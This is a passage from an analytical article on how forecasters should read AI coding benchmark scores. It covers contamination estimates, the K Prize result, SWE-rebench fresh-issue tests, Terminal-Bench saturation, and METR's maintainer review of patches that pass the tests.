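### Could contamination explain the K Prize gap?

The estimate of 5 to 15 points rests mainly on the disguise experiment, in which scores fell by 6 to 11 points on the full benchmark. Most leading models scored 8 to 12 points lower on new issues in early 2026, which is consistent with the estimate, although some of that drop must come from differences in difficulty. Contamination may add more than 15 points to the scores of a few models. It adds less to the scores of weak models, if only because they have fewer points to lose.

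The K Prize winner scored 7.5%, more than 50 points below the best public scores at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest proportional drop in any of the comparisons of solved tasks, losing about 55% of its score. Even if contamination caused that entire drop, the same proportional loss would reduce a score of 60% to about 27%, still well above 7.5%.

Badertdinov and colleagues' results also include SWE-bench Verified scores for models that could fit on the K Prize's reported hardware. These ranged from 4.9% (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) to 18.1% (Llama 3.3 70B). Teams could improve on those scores with better scaffolds and further training, but a model of this size could score in single digits even on problems whose answers had been public for more than a year.

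## How should a forecaster read a rising coding score?

An inflated score can still rise at the right speed, and forecasters usually care more about the speed. Suppose the top score on a public benchmark goes from 40% to 70% in a year, and someone also tests the same systems on fresh issues of equal difficulty. The fresh scores might look like either of the lower rows in this table:

| | Start of year | End of year | Gain in points |
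|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Fresh issues, if inflation is constant | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Fresh issues, if inflation grows | 30% | 40% | 10 |

With constant inflation, the public score is always 10 points too high, but its trend is right. With growing inflation, two thirds of the apparent gain is missing. The general relationship is:

gain on the public benchmark = gain on fresh issues + growth in inflation

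Inflation could grow if, for example, each generation of models trained on more copies of the benchmark's answers than the one before.

### The record from 2025 to 2026

Vals AI has run dozens of models on SWE-bench Verified with the same minimal scaffold. Its table of 1 September 2026 includes these models:

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | 54.4% |
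| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% |

The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4%, close behind Claude Opus 5. The gains were largest on the harder tasks. GPT-5 solved 26% of the 42 tasks that Vals AI lists as one to four hours of work, while Claude Opus 5 solved 90%.

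Contamination is unlikely to explain most of this rise. If it added 15 points (the top of the range estimated earlier for a typical strong model) to Claude Opus 5's score and none to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, it would account for 15 of the 42.6 points gained. The other 27.6 points would still be an improvement made in well under two years.

Scores on fresh issues rose too. On SWE-rebench, the best of the seven open-weight models in the spring 2025 comparison solved about 22% of the new issues. A September version of Kimi K2, then among the top three open models, solved 42.3% of the August 2025 batch. The open-weight GLM-5 solved 62.8% of the February 2026 issues, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%. The batches differ in difficulty and the rules changed between them, but a rise of about 40 points among open models is probably too large for those differences to explain.

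Over shorter periods, the public trend looks less reliable. Five models in the February 2026 results have a predecessor that SWE-rebench tested on the same 57 issues and that Vals AI also ran on SWE-bench Verified:

| Older and newer model | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on February 2026 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
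| GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 | −0.4 | −2.7 |

The newer models gained an average of 5.9 points on the public benchmark and 0.9 on the fresh issues. This would be consistent with growing inflation of public benchmark scores. But if two models disagree on 15% of 57 issues, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 10 points, so any single row is weak evidence. The fresh issues also left strong models little room to improve. No model solved more than 75.4% of them, even when an issue counted as solved if one of five attempts passed.

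### What the 7.5% figure would have missed

A forecaster who took the K Prize's 7.5% as the state of AI coding in July 2025 would have started more than 50 points below the best public scores. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the K Prize result and solved 69% of SWE-bench Verified. Subtracting 15 points from GPT-5's score for contamination would still have given a much better estimate of the best systems' ability than the K Prize score did.

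The forecaster would also have missed how quickly small open models, the kind the contest tested, were improving. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which could fit on the contest's reported hardware, solved 3.2% of SWE-rebench's issues from March and April 2025. Qwen3.5-27B, a slightly smaller model from the same developer, solved 58.9% of the issues from February 2026. Easier issues and looser rules may explain some of the difference, but surely not most of it.

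Qwen3.5-27B would not necessarily have scored 58.9% in the K Prize, because the contest probably penalised failed patches and reportedly allowed about six minutes per issue. Qwen 3.8 27B, a later model of the same size, averaged ten minutes per task in Vals AI's runs. Still, anyone who treated 7.5% as a lasting limit on small models would have been badly wrong within a year.

### When a benchmark fills up

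SWE-bench Verified is now saturated: its top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. The first seven models in Vals AI's table are within two points of each other, and the margin of error on a score of 97% from 500 tasks is about 1.5 points. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. Scores on a saturated benchmark have to rise more slowly because there is almost no room left to improve, and a forecaster should not mistake this for a slowdown in AI.

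Terminal-Bench 2 went from difficult to nearly saturated in less than a year. An AI system must complete its 89 tasks, such as training a text classifier or administering a server, by typing commands into a computer terminal. Konwinski helped develop the idea, and his Laude Institute hosts the benchmark. In *Benchtalks #1* (2026), an interview published by Snorkel AI, which produces training data and tests for AI, co-creator Alex Shaw recalled scores of 20–30% during development and 40–45% for the better models at release in November 2025. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's latest submissions scored around 75%, and systems with custom scaffolds reached 80%.

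Version 2.1 followed in May and corrected 28 tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% on 1 October 2026. The corrections made only a small difference. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and 76.4% on the corrected version.

Terminal-Bench 2 is public, so models could have trained on its solutions. Shaw acknowledged that his team had no way to detect this, but he believed that models had become better at this type of task. The team responded to both saturation and possible contamination by writing harder tasks, and in July 2026 it released Terminal-Bench 3.0. Six models that had scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on version 2.1 scored between 14.3% and 33.8% on the new version. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 widened from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points.

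The fall from 84% to 34% reflects harder tasks rather than worse models, just as the K Prize's low score partly reflects its rules. The new version also shows differences between models whose scores were close together on the old one.

If a benchmark has faulty tasks, a score can be suspicious even well below 100%. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even a system that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80%.

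### The limits of fresh-issue tests

Fresh issues prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they make it harder to compare scores over time. Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of SWE-rebench's issues in January 2026 and 58.5% in February, though the model had not changed. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February. A forecaster who saw only the Kimi scores might mistake the rise for an improvement in the model.

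However, SWE-rebench had changed its rules in February. It dropped a worked example from the instructions, removed its 80-step limit and began supplying the names of functions that some tests call. These changes help some models more than others. For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 154 steps per issue in February, so the old limit would have stopped many of its attempts.

Small samples add to the problem. If two monthly batches have 57 issues each, the difference between a model's scores on them has a margin of error of about 18 points. SWE-rebench lists an error of only 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure measures variation between five runs on the same issues, not how much the score would vary with a different set of 57. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the project has moved to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. For a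 score of 60%, this reduces the margin of error on a single batch from about 13 points to 9.

Fresh issues also become less reliable as tests over time, because later models may have trained on them. SWE-rebench publishes its tasks after using them, and in June 2026 Andriushchenko (2026) released a package of 860 tasks that anyone can run. The project counts an issue as fresh only if it is newer than the model's release, so the February issues are already not fresh for GPT-5.4, which is dated 5 March 2026.

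### Running old systems again

Testing an old system on each new batch of issues helps show whether scores rose because models improved or because the issues got easier. An open-weight model is ideal for this because testers can keep their own copy. If that copy's score rises, the cause must be the issues, the rules, the scaffold or luck.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved about 29–30% of SWE-rebench's issues in September 2025 and 33.3% in February 2026. This suggests that the test had become only slightly easier for that model, despite large swings in some other models' scores. This check costs only about $54 for five runs on 57 issues, at the listed 19 cents per problem.

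The best score on Terminal-Bench was 34.4% when version 3.0 came out in July 2026. Version 4.0 followed in August, with eight tasks removed and 20 revised. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at 64.8%, an apparent gain of 30.4 points in about two months. Six older models tested on both versions with the same agent software scored an average of 2.9 points higher on version 4.0. Subtracting this to adjust for the version change leaves a gain of about 27.5 points.

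Using several old systems is better than using one, because a change in the test can affect them very differently. Claude Fable 5 gained 10.7 points between the two versions, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.2. Using Fable 5 alone would have cut the estimated gain to less than 20 points.

Old models also have less information about recent versions of the software they repair. Their scores may fall on new issues for that reason alone, which would make the issues seem harder than they are and exaggerate the progress of newer models. Testers also have to keep running the old models, but SWE-rebench has retired all seven from its spring 2025 comparison, so none of them has a score on the February 2026 issues.

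### Passing tests and doing useful work

Even an uncontaminated score measures only whether patches pass tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of people who maintain the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project.

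The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the AI scores for the reviewers' strictness. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, METR counts this as 50%, because 34 is half of 68.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average than their automated test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

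The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. A human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer objects, but each model had one attempt. METR thinks that better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the standard for the models. On the other hand, the maintainers waived their usual requirement for tests when they reviewed the AI patches.

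From METR's evidence, a forecaster can be fairly confident that test scores overstated how much work was ready to use, but not that they overstated the rate of improvement. The share of patches that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones.

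A simple count of accepted patches can also hide progress. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the reason for many failures shifted from not passing the tests to poor code quality alone. A working patch that needs tidying is more useful to a maintainer than one that doesn't work.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, but later results suggest that the gap has not closed. Senior SWE-bench, a newer benchmark, scores the behaviour and quality of code separately. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks when only behaviour counted. The best score when quality also counts is 39.3%, by the later Claude Opus 5.5. Shaw likewise said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still added a great deal of complexity and had trouble building on its own work, even when systems were scoring 80% on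 his benchmark.

This gap may help explain an earlier METR result. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

### A checklist for headline scores

- Who could enter? If the rules excluded the strongest models, the winning score does not show what AI can do.
- What resources did the systems have? Look for limits on hardware, time and tokens, and check the settings. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent scored 83.4% on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard but 57.3% in Vals AI's run, where it spent less than four minutes per task on average.
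- How did the graders award points? A score may count passing tests, subtract for failures or depend on human review.
- How many tasks were there? For scores near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of tasks. That is 10 points for 100 tasks and 4.5 for 500.
- What is the baseline? The most useful comparison is an older system's score on the same tasks, under the same rules.
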